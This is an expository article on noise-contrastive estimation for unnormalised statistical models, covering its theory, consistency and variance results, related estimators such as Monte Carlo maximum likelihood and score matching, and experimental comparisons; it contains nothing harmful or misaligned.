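# Noise-contrastive estimation and its relation to contrastive representation learning

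## What problem was noise-contrastive estimation meant to solve?

Noise-contrastive estimation is a statistical method that fits a probability model to data by training a classifier to tell the data from artificial noise. It is meant for models where the constant that would make the probabilities add up to one cannot be computed. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), *Noise-contrastive estimation*, named the method and developed its theory, a year after a first conference paper on the same idea. Their fullest account is a journal article, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models*. Other researchers later applied the method to language modelling. InfoNCE, a loss function named partly after the method in 2018, is used in much of contrastive representation learning, in which a neural network learns reusable descriptions of images, sound or text by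 picking out true pairs from false ones. The later work's debt to the earlier is less obvious than the shared name suggests, and assessing it requires knowing what the original method was for.

### Density estimation and maximum likelihood

Density estimation is the task of estimating an unknown distribution, p_d, from a sample of observations. (Strictly, continuous quantities have densities and discrete ones have probabilities, but nearly everything below holds for both.) In the parametric version, a statistician assumes that p_d belongs to a chosen family of distributions p(x; θ) and looks for the value of θ at which p(x; θ) matches p_d.

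The standard way to find θ is maximum likelihood, which chooses the value under which the observed sample is most probable. If a coin with probability θ of heads lands heads seven times in ten, the probability of that sequence is θ⁷(1 − θ)³, which peaks at θ = 0.7. With many independent observations, it is easier to add logarithms than to multiply probabilities, so the usual practice is to maximise the sum of ln p(x; θ) over the sample. The method works because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must sum to one. Raising θ makes the seven heads more probable but the three tails less probable, and above 0.7 the second effect is larger.

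### Models that do not add up to one

Many useful models assign values that do not automatically sum to 1, as probabilities must. For example, neighbouring pixels in a black-and-white picture tend to match, so a model of two neighbours might assign the value *a* to each matching pair (black-black and white-white) and 1 to each mismatched pair. With *a* = 3, the four values are 3, 3, 1 and 1. A given matching pair is then three times as likely as a given mismatched one, but the values sum to 8, so each must be divided by 8 to give a probability.

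A non-negative function of this kind, which gives relative probabilities without having to sum to one, is an unnormalised model. Write it φ(x; θ). The total by which one must divide is the partition function, Z:

p(x; θ) = φ(x; θ) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ φ(x; θ) over all possible x,

with an integral in place of the sum when x is continuous. Z is a function of the parameters. For the pixel pairs it is 2*a* + 2, so it changes whenever *a* does.

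When Z can be computed, maximum likelihood is routine. Suppose eight of ten observed pairs match. The log-likelihood is 8 ln *a* − 10 ln(2*a* + 2), which peaks at *a* = 4. Z is then 10, and the four probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Matching pairs have a total probability of 0.8, the same as their share of the data.

Unnormalised models are attractive because they give the modeller freedom to choose any function that scores configurations, including a neural network, and take its exponential. Gibbs distributions in physics and Markov networks in statistics have this form. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (Ou, 2022) contrasts unnormalised models with those that are normalised by construction, such as autoregressive models, which generate a sequence one element at a time and assign each element a proper probability.

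The difficulty is computing the normalizing constant Z, which requires a sum or integral over all possible inputs. Even if each of the 625 pixels in a 25 by 25 image patch could only be black or white, the sum would run over 2⁶²⁵ configurations, roughly 10¹⁸⁸. Gutmann and Hyvärinen modelled grey-scale patches of this size in their 2012 article. They first compressed each patch to 160 numbers, which kept 93% of the variance, but a grid with ten points along each of 160 axes still has 10¹⁶⁰ points. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, called the numerical integral practically impossible for almost any dimension above two. This is certainly true for 160 dimensions, though it seems too pessimistic for three or four.

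Language models have a milder version of the problem. If a model rates every word in an 80,000-word vocabulary as the possible next word of a sentence, Z is a sum of only 80,000 terms. Computing that sum once is feasible, but the ratings depend on the preceding words, so Z differs for every context and has to be recomputed at every position in the training text.

### Why maximum likelihood cannot do without the partition function

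For an unnormalised model and a sample of T observations, the log-likelihood is

Σ ln φ(xₜ; θ) − T ln Z(θ).

Only the first term is easy to compute, but dropping the second gives the wrong model. In the pixel example, that leaves 8 ln *a*, which grows without limit as *a* grows, so the "best" model would be one in which neighbouring pixels never differ, although two of the ten pairs did. Hyvärinen gives a case that fails in the opposite direction. The unnormalised Gaussian bell curve has height 1 at its centre and falls away on both sides. Without Z, every data point gets the largest possible value when the curve is infinitely wide and equals 1 everywhere, so the fitted model is flat.

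A subtler shortcut is to replace −ln Z(θ) with a free parameter c and estimate c from the data along with θ. The log-likelihood of the ten pixel pairs then becomes 8 ln *a* + 10c. Raising c by one adds ten, whatever *a* is, so the likelihood has no maximum. This happens because the probabilities no longer have to sum to one, and only that requirement made a higher probability at one point mean lower probabilities elsewhere.

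So maximum likelihood needs Z as a function of θ, recomputed at every θ that the search visits. This is wasteful, because only the final estimate has to be a proper distribution. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore wanted an objective in which c could be one more parameter, with a maximum at the correct value.

### What was available before 2010

Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, credited to a 1994 paper by the statistician Charles Geyer, keeps the likelihood and approximates Z by sampling. One draws points from a known distribution, divides φ at each point by the probability of drawing it, and averages the results. For the pixel pairs with *a* = 4, drawing all four configurations equally often gives 4 ÷ ¼ = 16 half the time and 1 ÷ ¼ = 4 the other half, which average to the correct Z of 10. Geyer also described how to do maximum likelihood with Markov chains, which produce samples by a long series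 of small random changes. Sampling from a known distribution works poorly when that distribution is a poor match for the model, because most draws land where φ is negligible and a few rare ones account for nearly all of the sum. Miasojedow, Niemiro and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Monte Carlo Maximum Likelihood*, describe cases where most weights are practically zero and a few are very large. They also derive the best distribution to sample from, but note that its normalising constant might be even harder to compute than the original one.

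Contrastive divergence avoids the slow sampling needed to estimate the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which to adjust the parameters. This gradient is the average of ∇ ln φ over the data minus its average over samples from the model. Getting fair samples means running a Markov chain until it settles, which is slow, and the samples vary so much that they can obscure the gradient. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, started the chain at the data points instead and stopped it after one full step. The update then makes the data more probable relative to these slightly distorted copies. It omits one term of the exact derivative, which Hinton justified by simulations in which the term was small and seldom opposed the others. The method needs little computation, but the update does not directly optimise any known objective, so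 it is hard to tell when to stop. Hinton also pointed out that if the chain moves very slowly, the copies resemble the data and the contrastive divergence is small, however bad the model is.

Score matching avoids Z, so it needs neither sampling nor an approximation of Z. Since ln p(x; θ) = ln φ(x; θ) − ln Z(θ), and Z does not depend on x, the slope of ln p with respect to x is the same as the slope of ln φ. (Hyvärinen calls this slope the score. It is unrelated to the scores that networks assign to candidates in later contrastive methods.) The estimator picks the θ whose slopes are closest, in average squared distance, to those of the data distribution. The data distribution's slopes are unknown, but Hyvärinen used partial integration to show that they affect the distance only through a constant. The rest is an average over the data of an expression in the first and second derivatives of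 ln φ. For a Gaussian with mean zero and precision m (one over the variance), the quantity to minimise is −m + ½m² × (average of x²). Its minimum is at m = 1/(average of x²), which is also the maximum likelihood estimate. The method requires continuous data, which rules out words, and a model smooth enough to differentiate twice. For elaborate models the second derivatives become unwieldy.

Each method thus worked well in some cases, and Gutmann and Hyvärinen later compared their own method with all three. None of the three offered a simple objective function that would work for both discrete and continuous data and estimate Z along with the other parameters.

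### A classifier's odds are a density ratio

The missing piece came from classification. Mix the data with an equal number of points drawn from a noise distribution p_n whose formula is known, and ask of any point u in the mixture how likely it is to be data. By Bayes' rule the answer is p_d(u) / (p_d(u) + p_n(u)). The odds, meaning the probability of "data" divided by the probability of "noise", are therefore

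p_d(u) / p_n(u).

This is a density ratio, which measures how much more probable u is under the data distribution than under the noise distribution. If there are K noise points for each data point, the odds that u came from the data are this ratio divided by K.

Logistic regression is the standard way to learn such odds from labelled examples. It converts a function G(u) into a probability h(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−G(u))) and adjusts G to maximise the total log-probability of the correct labels. If a fraction q of the points near some u are data, the average contribution of those points is q ln h + (1 − q) ln(1 − h), which is largest when h = q. With enough examples and a flexible enough G, h therefore approaches the true fraction of data at every point, and G approaches the logarithm of the odds.

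Suppose the pixel pairs have true probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the noise is uniform, with probability 0.25 for each pair. An ideal classifier gives each matching pair odds of 1.6 and each mismatched pair odds of 0.4. Multiplying these odds by the known noise probability of 0.25 gives 0.4 and 0.1. These probabilities are correctly scaled, even though the classifier's only information about the data came from samples.

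Gutmann and Hyvärinen acknowledged that this connection was already known, citing the textbook by Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman, which discusses density estimation by logistic regression. In the classical version, the model inside the classifier is a normalised density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's contribution was to prove that the same principle works for an unnormalised model, with c left free.

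### Estimating a density or learning a representation

A classifier trained this way can serve two goals. One is to estimate the density, which is useful for judging how probable an image is, generating new images, or supplying prior knowledge to a further calculation. This requires accurate odds and a known p_n to convert them back into probabilities. The other goal is to learn a representation, which consists of intermediate values that the trained network computes and that can be used in other tasks. For this purpose, the odds can be badly off and the formula for the noise can be unknown, provided that the network has picked up the structure of the data.

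The first paper on the idea, Gutmann and Hyvärinen's *Learning features by contrasting natural images with noise* (2009), pursued the second goal. It argued that anyone who only wants to find structure in images can train a classifier instead of estimating the density, which is difficult. Gutmann and Hyvärinen called this "contrastive feature learning". They took 80,000 patches of natural images, each 14 by 14 pixels, and an equal number of noise patches with the same mean and the same correlations between pixels, so the classifier had to rely on other differences. Linear and quadratic classifiers therefore did no better than chance, with error rates of about 50% and 52%. More suitable nonlinear classifiers learned detectors for edges at particular places and angles, much like the features that researchers had obtained from full probability models of images. Even the best of these classifiers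 mislabelled about a fifth of its training patches, which is a poor result for classification, but the aim was to learn features.

In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Hyvärinen calls this "the very first paper on noise-contrastive estimation". The 2010 paper turned to density estimation, which required the classifier to yield correct probabilities, not just good features.

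## How does telling data from noise recover a density?

In their 2009 study of natural images, Gutmann and Hyvärinen computed the classifier's log-odds with a free-form network, a sum of feature outputs plus an adjustable offset. Noise-contrastive estimation replaces that network with a density model. *Unsupervised Learning by Discriminating Data from Artificial Noise* (Gutmann, 2010), a talk recorded at a workshop in December 2009, presented the method under its present name. The conference paper of May 2010 used as many noise points as data points, and the 2012 journal article allowed more noise points.

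### Putting the model inside the classifier

Take T data points x₁, x₂, … from the unknown distribution p_d, and draw K times as many noise points y₁, y₂, … from a known distribution p_n. Suppose for the moment that a model p_m describes the data correctly. A point picked at random from the mixture is K times as likely to be noise as data, so by Bayes' rule a point at u is data with probability

h(u) = p_m(u) / (p_m(u) + K p_n(u)).

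Dividing top and bottom by p_m(u) turns this into the logistic function from the previous section, h(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−G(u))), with

G(u) = ln p_m(u) − ln p_n(u) − ln K.

The user knows p_n and K, so ln p_m is the only adjustable part of G, and training the classifier fits the model. An ordinary classifier would instead learn whatever function G best separates the two classes.

If the model is unnormalised, one writes ln p_m(u) = ln φ(u; θ) + c, with the free parameter c in place of −ln Z(θ). Gutmann and Hyvärinen then choose θ and c to maximise

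J(θ, c) = (1/T) [ Σ ln h(xₜ) + Σ ln(1 − h(yₜ)) ],

where the first sum runs over the T data points and the second over the KT noise points. Apart from the division by T, this is the log-likelihood of the labels "data" and "noise". It is never above zero, and it approaches zero only if the classifier is nearly certain, and right, about every point.

Maximum likelihood fails when c is free because raising c always increases the likelihood. In J, raising c increases h everywhere, which improves the terms for the data but worsens the terms for the noise. These effects cancel at the best c, where the values of h over all (K + 1)T points sum to T. The expected number of data points under the classifier then equals the actual number.

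The whole procedure is short:

1. Choose a noise distribution p_n that is easy to sample from and has a known formula.
2. Draw K noise points for every data point.
3. Set G(u) = ln φ(u; θ) + c − ln(K p_n(u)).
4. Adjust θ and c together, for example by gradient ascent, until J stops rising.
5. Take e^c φ(u; θ) as the estimated density and e^(−c) as the estimate of Z.

### Two outcomes and a bell curve

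Suppose that the data take two values, with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, that the noise takes each value half the time, and that K = 1. The ideal classifier gives the first value a probability of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6 of being data, and the second a probability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3. The corresponding odds are 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying them by the noise probability of 0.5 recovers the data probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25, as with the pixel pairs.

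We now fit an unnormalised model that assigns *a* to the first value and 1 to the second. To produce the ideal odds, *a*e^c must equal 0.75 and e^c must equal 0.25, so *a* = 3 and c = −ln 4. The partition function at *a* = 3 is 3 + 1 = 4, so c equals −ln Z. With unlimited data, J at this solution is about −1.32. Doubling or halving both model values keeps their ratio correct but makes the scale wrong, and either change lowers J to −1.43.

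Gutmann's lecture slides *Noise-Contrastive Estimation and its Generalizations* (2016) illustrate the same thing with a continuous variable. The model is a bell curve centred on zero, ln p_m(u) = −θu²/2 + c, with unknown precision θ and normaliser c. The true precision is 1, the noise is also Gaussian, and K = 10. Gutmann plots J over θ and c and marks the curve of normalised models, where c = ½ ln(θ/2π). Maximum likelihood has to stay on that curve, but optimising J can start anywhere and pass through functions that are not probability distributions, because only the end point needs to lie on the curve. At the true precision, c = −½ ln 2π, or about −0.92.

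A classifier can find θ and c at the same time. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2, and hence a precision of 0.25. The two quadratic terms in G combine, so G is a straight line in u² with slope (0.25 − θ)/2. Fitting it is ordinary logistic regression with u² as the only input. A slope of −0.375 means θ = 1, and subtracting the known constants of the noise from the intercept gives c. How the odds change with u determines the shape of the density, and their overall level determines its scale.

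### What the theorems guarantee

These examples could be lucky, so consider the general case. Imagine unlimited data and a model that can take any positive value at any point. J is then a sum or integral over all points u of

p_d(u) ln h(u) + K p_n(u) ln(1 − h(u)).

Since the model is free at every point, one can maximise each term on its own. The derivative of the term with respect to ln p_m(u) works out as

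K p_n(u) × (p_d(u) − p_m(u)) / (p_m(u) + K p_n(u)).

This is positive while the model's value is too low, negative while it is too high, and zero only when p_m(u) = p_d(u). That is the core of Theorem 1 in Gutmann and Hyvärinen, which states that J has its maximum at ln p_m = ln p_d and no other extremum, provided that p_n is nonzero wherever p_d is. The theorem needs no normalisation constraint on p_m, because p_d sums to one and so does any function that equals it everywhere. The correct scale comes from the noise density. If a user wrote down p_n with every value doubled, the estimated density would be double its correct value too.

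In practice the data are finite and the model has a limited number of parameters. Theorem 2 covers this case on the assumption that the model family contains the truth, meaning that some θ* and c* reproduce p_d exactly. As the number of data points grows, with K fixed, the values that maximise J then converge in probability to θ* and c*. This makes the method a consistent estimator. The theorem has three conditions:

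- (a) p_n is nonzero wherever p_d is nonzero.
- (b) The largest gap, over all parameter values, between J computed from the sample and J for unlimited data shrinks to zero.
- (c) The matrix ∫ g(u) g(u)ᵀ P(u) p_d(u) du has full rank. Here g(u) is the gradient of ln p_m(u) with respect to all the parameters, including c, at their true values, and P(u) = K p_n(u) / (p_d(u) + K p_n(u)) is the probability that a point at u is noise.

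Condition (a) matters most in practice. Where p_n is zero, h equals 1 whatever positive value the model takes, so J is flat and the data there carry no information about the density. Gutmann and Hyvärinen give the extreme case of data that are always positive and noise that is always negative. A classifier can separate the two perfectly by sign without learning anything about how the positive values are distributed. Gaussian noise meets the condition for any continuous data because its density is positive everywhere. Uniform noise meets it only if its range covers the range of the data. A noise distribution that meets the condition can still be a poor choice.

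Condition (b) is needed because the estimator maximizes J over all parameter values. The law of large numbers ensures that J converges at each parameter value separately. But at every sample size, J could still by chance be higher at some distant value than at the true one, with a different distant value each time. If J is close to its limit at all parameter values at once, its maximizer must lie near the maximizer of the limit.

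Condition (c) rules out parameters whose effects on the classifier cannot be separated. Suppose a modeller gives φ an adjustable scale factor b and also adds c. The classifier depends on these two parameters only through ln b + c, so changing both while keeping that sum constant leaves the classifier unchanged. The matrix then loses rank, and no amount of data can determine either value. The factor P(u) gives little weight to regions where noise is much rarer than data, so the parameters must have an effect where the two overlap.

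Gutmann and Hyvärinen describe their assumptions as no stronger than those of maximum likelihood. That is fair for (b) and (c), which have direct counterparts in maximum likelihood. Condition (a) is an additional assumption, but it is easy to satisfy because the user chooses the noise. Statisticians still use the theorem in this form. *Calibrating simplified vine copulas with a noise contrastive estimation approach* (2026), for example, cites the same three conditions when it uses the method to correct simplified models of the dependence among many variables.

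The assumption that the family contains the truth is much stronger. If the data again have probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, but the model wrongly treats both outcomes as equally likely, only c is left to estimate. With noise of (0.5, 0.5) and K = 1, the fitted values are both 0.5. With noise of (0.8, 0.2), they are both about 0.6, so they sum to about 1.2, even with unlimited data. No value of c makes the derivative vanish at both outcomes, so the fit is a compromise between them. When the model is wrong, normalisation is therefore no longer automatic, and the fit depends on the choice of noise.

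Two smaller reservations apply even to a correct model. First, the theorem is about the global maximum of J, but with finitely many parameters an optimiser can get stuck in a local maximum. Second, c is exact only in the limit of infinite data. Gutmann and Hyvärinen tested the method on 500 randomly drawn five-dimensional Gaussians, with 15 parameters for the shape and one for c, and treated the normaliser as unknown although it has a formula. The errors in the shape and in c both fell steadily as the sample grew. In individual runs, however, c was somewhat too high or too low, and when it was too high the fitted model could appear to describe fresh data better than the true distribution did. Model comparisons that use c need to account for this error.

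### The logistic loss is one choice among many

Nothing in the argument so far depends on logarithms of h in particular. Pihlaja, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *A Family of Computationally Efficient and Simple Estimators for Unnormalized Statistical Models*, replaced them with two general functions. Write q(u) = p_m(u)/p_n(u) for the model's density ratio and take equal amounts of data and noise. The objective is

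(average of g₁(q) over the data) − (average of g₂(q) over the noise).

Setting the derivative at a point to zero gives p_d/p_n = g₂′(q)/g₁′(q). The solution is the true density ratio whenever g₂′(q)/g₁′(q) = q, so every increasing pair of functions with this property yields an estimator that can treat c as a parameter. Some members of the family are:

| Estimator | g₁(q) | g₂(q) | Weight of a data point in the gradient | Weight of a noise point in the gradient |
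|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | ln q | q | 1 | q |
| Noise-contrastive estimation | ln(q/(1 + q)) | ln(1 + q) | 1/(1 + q) | q/(1 + q) |
| Inverse importance sampling | −1/q | ln q | 1/q | 1 |
| Polynomial | q | q²/2 | q | q² |
| Inverse polynomial | −1/(2q²) | −1/q | 1/q² | 1/q |

The importance-sampling row is equivalent to Geyer's Monte Carlo maximum likelihood. Up to a constant, the row's objective is the average of ln φ over the data, plus c, minus e^c Ẑ, where Ẑ is the average of φ/p_n over the noise. For any θ, c = −ln Ẑ maximizes this objective. Substituting it leaves the average of ln φ minus ln Ẑ, less a constant, which is Geyer's objective. Geyer's method and noise-contrastive estimation can therefore use the same data, noise and free constant, and differ only in the loss.

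The difference is large when the noise fits badly. In importance sampling, a noise point at which the model's density is a thousand times the noise density gets a weight of 1,000 in the gradient, whereas in noise-contrastive estimation no weight can exceed 1. Pihlaja and colleagues compared the estimators on four-dimensional data made by mixing independent heavy-tailed sources, with Gaussian noise, whose tails are thinner. The polynomial estimator did not converge. Importance sampling gave acceptable results at the sample sizes they tried, although in theory its error for this model has infinite variance. The other three behaved as the consistency theorem predicts, and noise-contrastive estimation was slightly the best. They also computed the optimal pair of functions numerically. It was close to the logistic pair for the heavy-tailed sources but lay between the logistic pair and importance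 sampling for light-tailed ones, so the logistic loss is a robust compromise but not always optimal.

Gutmann and Hirayama (2011), in *Bregman divergence as general framework to estimate unnormalized statistical models*, found a simpler description of the same family. A Bregman divergence measures the difference between two numbers *a* and *b* with the help of a convex function Ψ. It is the height of Ψ at *a* above the tangent line drawn at *b*:

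Ψ(*a*) − Ψ(*b*) − Ψ′(*b*)(*a* − *b*).

This is zero when *a* = *b* and positive otherwise. With Ψ(u) = u², for instance, it is the squared difference (*a* − *b*)². Let *a* be the true ratio p_d/(K p_n) at some point and *b* the model's ratio p_m/(K p_n), and average the divergence over the noise distribution. The true ratio is unknown, but Ψ(*a*) does not depend on the model, so we can drop it. The only other term containing *a* is −Ψ′(*b*)*a*. Its average over the noise is 1/K times the average of −Ψ′(*b*) over the data, because p_n × p_d/(K p_n) = p_d/K. Samples of data and noise are therefore enough to estimate the part of the average that depends on the model. The choice Ψ(u) = u ln u − (1 + u) ln(1 + u) gives noise-contrastive estimation, and u ln u gives importance sampling.

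Every member of the family fits a density ratio, and they differ in how they penalise errors of different sizes. Gutmann and Hirayama showed that the derivation works equally well for discrete variables, which the early papers had not covered and which language models would need. They also showed that when a density is a product of factors, adding the factors one at a time is equivalent to boosting, a standard way of building a classifier from many simple parts. Finally, they showed that if the "noise" consists of slightly disturbed copies of the data, the objective becomes that of score matching as the disturbance shrinks.

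Estimating a normalising constant by comparing two samples is an even older idea. Noise-contrastive estimation was new in 2010 because it estimated θ as well. The review *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (Martino, 2026) shows that when θ is fixed at its true value and only Z is estimated, the method coincides with reverse logistic regression and with the optimal form of bridge sampling. Statisticians use both methods to estimate normalising constants from samples of two or more distributions. Martino also connects them to Bennett's acceptance ratio, which comes from statistical physics.

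### What the unified view adds

Ryu, Shah and Wornell (2025), in *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation*, took the Bregman description as their starting point and asked which other estimators it covers. Their main device removes c. They divide φ by a quantity computed from the noise,

Z_α(θ) = (average of (φ/p_n)^α over the noise)^(1/α),

and apply to the result a loss from a one-parameter family based on powers of the density ratio. With α = 1, Z_α is the ordinary partition function. The estimator is then maximum likelihood if one can compute Z exactly, and Monte Carlo maximum likelihood if one estimates it from noise samples. As α approaches 0, Z_α becomes a geometric mean, which for some models and noise distributions has a simple formula. There the estimator coincides with one that researchers on graphical models had developed separately.

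Ryu and colleagues proved that, for every loss in this power family, dividing by Z_α gives the same θ as leaving c free. This extends the importance sampling calculation above. For these losses, estimating the constant as a parameter and computing it from the noise are the same estimator. The original form of noise-contrastive estimation uses the logistic loss, which is not in the power family, so the theorem does not show that it is the same method as Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, although the two are related.

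Ryu and colleagues also corrected a claim about score matching. In 2018 Ceylan and Gutmann proposed a conditional version of the method, which makes its noise by adding a small random displacement to each data point. The classifier compares φ at the two positions, so Z cancels. With unlimited samples, the objective approaches that of score matching as the displacements shrink, and Ceylan and Gutmann took this as support for the method. Ryu and colleagues showed that the objective behaves differently with a finite sample. If ε is the size of the displacements, the score-matching part of the objective is proportional to ε². Another part is proportional to ε and averages to zero over many displacements but not over a few. When ε is very small, this random part outweighs the score-matching part. In a test with 10,000 points from a bell curve with mean 1, the method estimated the mean fairly well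 for ε of 0.01 or more. For smaller ε it did so only with many displaced copies of each point.

The 2012 theorems describe the limit of infinite data and do not bound the error for a finite sample. Ryu and colleagues derived finite-sample bounds for exponential families, in which ln φ is a weighted sum of fixed functions of the data. They believe these bounds are the first for nearly all the estimators in their study. With n data points and a proportional number of noise points, the error in θ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate for parametric estimation. The proof requires that the functions and the range of parameters be bounded, and that large parameter values be penalized. The constant in front of 1/√n can grow exponentially with the size of the permitted parameter range, so the guarantee may require an impractical amount of data for a large model.

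## How accurate are the estimates, and what do they cost?

A rate of 1/√n describes how quickly errors shrink as data accumulate, but not how large they are. For large samples, an exact formula gives their size and shows how much accuracy improves with more noise points.

### The size of the errors

Let T be the number of data points. Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved in 2012 that, as T grows with K fixed, the errors in the estimated parameters, multiplied by √T, approach a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix

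Σ = M⁻¹ − (1 + 1/K) M⁻¹ m mᵀ M⁻¹.

Here M is the matrix ∫ g(u) g(u)ᵀ P(u) p_d(u) du from condition (c) of the consistency theorem, and m is the vector ∫ g(u) P(u) p_d(u) du. As in the theorem, g(u) is the gradient of ln p_m(u) and P(u) is the probability that a point at u is noise. The total mean squared error across all parameters is about the trace of Σ divided by T.

M measures how much information the labels give about the parameters. A region adds to M if data often fall there, the parameters affect the model's value there, and noise is common enough there for the classifier to compare with the data. If each point were randomly chosen to be data or noise, the covariance would be M⁻¹. The user instead fixes the numbers of data and noise points in advance, which removes some randomness, and the second term is the resulting reduction. When c is a free parameter, only the variance of c is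 reduced. Because ln p_m rises one for one with c at every point, the entry of g for c is always 1, and m is the column of M for c. M⁻¹m is therefore 1 in the position for c and 0 elsewhere, so the second term reduces the variance of c by 1 + 1/K.

Take again the data with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the noise that takes each value half the time, and the model with values *a* and 1. The formula gives

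variance of ln *a* = (5.33 + 4/K)/T, variance of c = (3 + 1/K)/T.

Maximum likelihood would give 5.33 and 3. The rest of the variance comes from the noise sample, which rarely splits exactly in half and so adds a small error to the classifier's fit. The variance of ln *a* is 75% higher than under maximum likelihood when K = 1, and 7.5% higher when K = 10.

### The limit of unlimited noise

As K grows, P approaches 1 everywhere and the noise distribution drops out of Σ. For a normalised model, m becomes the average of g over the data, which is zero because any parameter change that makes some outcomes more probable makes others less probable by the same total. Σ then reduces to the inverse of the Fisher information, ∫ g gᵀ p_d du, which is the standard measure of how much information an observation provides about the parameters. By the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimator can have a smaller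 variance, and maximum likelihood attains the bound for large samples. With enough noise samples, noise-contrastive estimation of a normalised model is therefore as efficient as maximum likelihood for any noise distribution that covers the data.

The 2012 article had only numerical evidence of this for unnormalised models. Uehara, Matsuda and Komaki (2018) proved it in *Analysis of Noise Contrastive Estimation from the Perspective of Asymptotic Variance*. With unlimited noise, the estimate of θ has the same variance as if one could compute Z and use maximum likelihood, so having to estimate c adds no variance. At any finite K the variance is higher. Even with noise drawn from the data distribution itself, it is 1 + 1/K times the maximum likelihood variance.

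If data are limited and computation is plentiful, increasing K always helps. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (2022) assumes that computation is proportional to the total number of data and noise points. If that total is fixed, adding noise means using less data. In the two-outcome example, the variance of the estimate of ln *a* is then more than three times as large with K = 10 as with K = 1.

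### Tests on data with a known answer

Gutmann and Hyvärinen checked the formula on independent component analysis (ICA), a model in which each observation is a mixture of independent hidden sources. They used four sources with a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, and mixed them with a random 4 × 4 matrix. They then estimated the 16 numbers that undo the mixing, along with c, which they treated as unknown although it has a formula. The noise was Gaussian, with the same covariance as the data.

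Across 500 such problems, raising K, the number of noise points per data point, from 1 to 10 cut the mean squared error for the matrix by 53% on average. Raising it from 10 to 100 cut the remaining error by only 18%. For c the reductions were 60% and 17%. For large samples the errors matched the predictions from Σ. At every K tested, the variance for the matrix was almost the same for a model with a free normaliser as for one normalised in advance.

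High-dimensional data need more noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen repeated the experiment with n = 10 to 80 sources and found that, at a fixed K, the method fell further behind maximum likelihood as n grew. When they increased K in proportion to n, keeping it between n/2 and n, the mean squared error stayed at about two to four times that of maximum likelihood. For 80 dimensions and 80,000 observations, this means 3.2 to 6.4 million noise points. That is a lot, but the number grows far more slowly than the exponential rate that makes numerical integration hopeless. They used only orthogonal mixing matrices in this experiment, to separate the effect of dimension from that of badly conditioned matrices, so real problems could be harder.

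### Accuracy for a given running time

To compare how accurate an estimate each method gives in a given time, Gutmann and Hyvärinen generated 8,000 observations from a ten-dimensional ICA model, with 100 different mixing matrices, and recorded both the error and the running time. They ran noise-contrastive estimation and Monte Carlo maximum likelihood with the same Gaussian noise and with K from 1 to 1,000. They also tested score matching, contrastive divergence, and persistent contrastive divergence, which continues its Markov chains from one update to the next instead of restarting them at the data.

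With Laplacian sources, noise-contrastive estimation had the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. The data had heavier tails than the noise, which hurts importance sampling. Score matching needs derivatives that the log of the Laplacian density lacks, because the density has a kink at its peak. Gutmann and Hyvärinen therefore had to use a smooth approximation, which probably caused score matching's large error.

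The ranking changed when the sources came from the logistic distribution, which is smooth and has thinner tails. Noise-contrastive estimation and Monte Carlo maximum likelihood performed equally well. Score matching reached its accuracy about 20 times faster than either, although both could become more accurate than score matching with a large enough K. Both forms of contrastive divergence also had a better trade-off between accuracy and running time than noise-contrastive estimation. With a long running time, noise-contrastive estimation and both forms of contrastive divergence came close to the accuracy of maximum likelihood on both kinds of data.

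These timings depend on choices that favoured different methods. Noise-contrastive estimation used a conjugate gradient optimiser that processed all the data at every step, while contrastive divergence used batches of 100 points. Gutmann and Hyvärinen acknowledged that small batches might also speed up their own method. They tuned the step sizes of contrastive divergence using the true parameters, which are unknown for real data. Noise-contrastive estimation and Monte Carlo maximum likelihood both used Gaussian noise, which is a poor choice for heavy-tailed data, so Gutmann and Hyvärinen warned against reading the results as a general verdict on either method. They added that the differences might not hold for other kinds of data or in very high dimensions. The safest conclusion is that noise-contrastive estimation works better for heavy-tailed data and score matching for smooth, simple models.

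### Why the logistic loss beats importance sampling

The advantage over Monte Carlo maximum likelihood turned out to be general. In *Noise contrastive estimation: asymptotics, comparison with MC-MLE*, Riou-Durand and Chopin (2018) analysed both methods with the same data and the same noise. If the data stay fixed and the number of noise points N grows, both estimates approach the maximum likelihood estimate with an error of order 1/√N. The gap between them is of order 1/N, so with enough noise the two methods give nearly the same estimate.

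If the numbers of data and noise points grow together at a fixed K, noise-contrastive estimation and Monte Carlo maximum likelihood can differ in accuracy. Riou-Durand and Chopin proved that the large-sample variance of noise-contrastive estimation is then never higher than that of Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, for any K and any noise distribution, provided that the noise points are independent of one another. They expect the same for noise from a Markov chain but could not prove it. Unlike noise-contrastive estimation, Monte Carlo maximum likelihood also requires the squared ratio of model to noise to have a finite average over the noise, a condition that fails when the noise has much thinner tails than the data.

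Riou-Durand and Chopin compared noise-contrastive estimation with Monte Carlo maximum likelihood on 1,000 observations from a three-dimensional Gaussian restricted to positive values, which makes its normaliser hard to compute. Over 1,000 repetitions, Monte Carlo maximum likelihood had the larger mean squared error at every setting. The gap widened as K fell from 100 towards 1 and as the spread of the noise moved away from its best value. They recommend noise-contrastive estimation as the default for unnormalised models. Their theorem justifies preferring it to Monte Carlo maximum likelihood, but the earlier results for logistic sources show that noise-contrastive estimation is not always the best choice.

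Uehara and colleagues proved the stronger result that, among the density-ratio losses in the family of Pihlaja and colleagues, the logistic loss with K built in has the smallest large-sample variance, whatever the noise distribution. In their numerical search, Pihlaja and colleagues had found less favourable results for this loss on light-tailed data. As K grows, the optimal loss approaches the importance-sampling loss, which is consistent with Riou-Durand and Chopin's finding that the two estimators converge.

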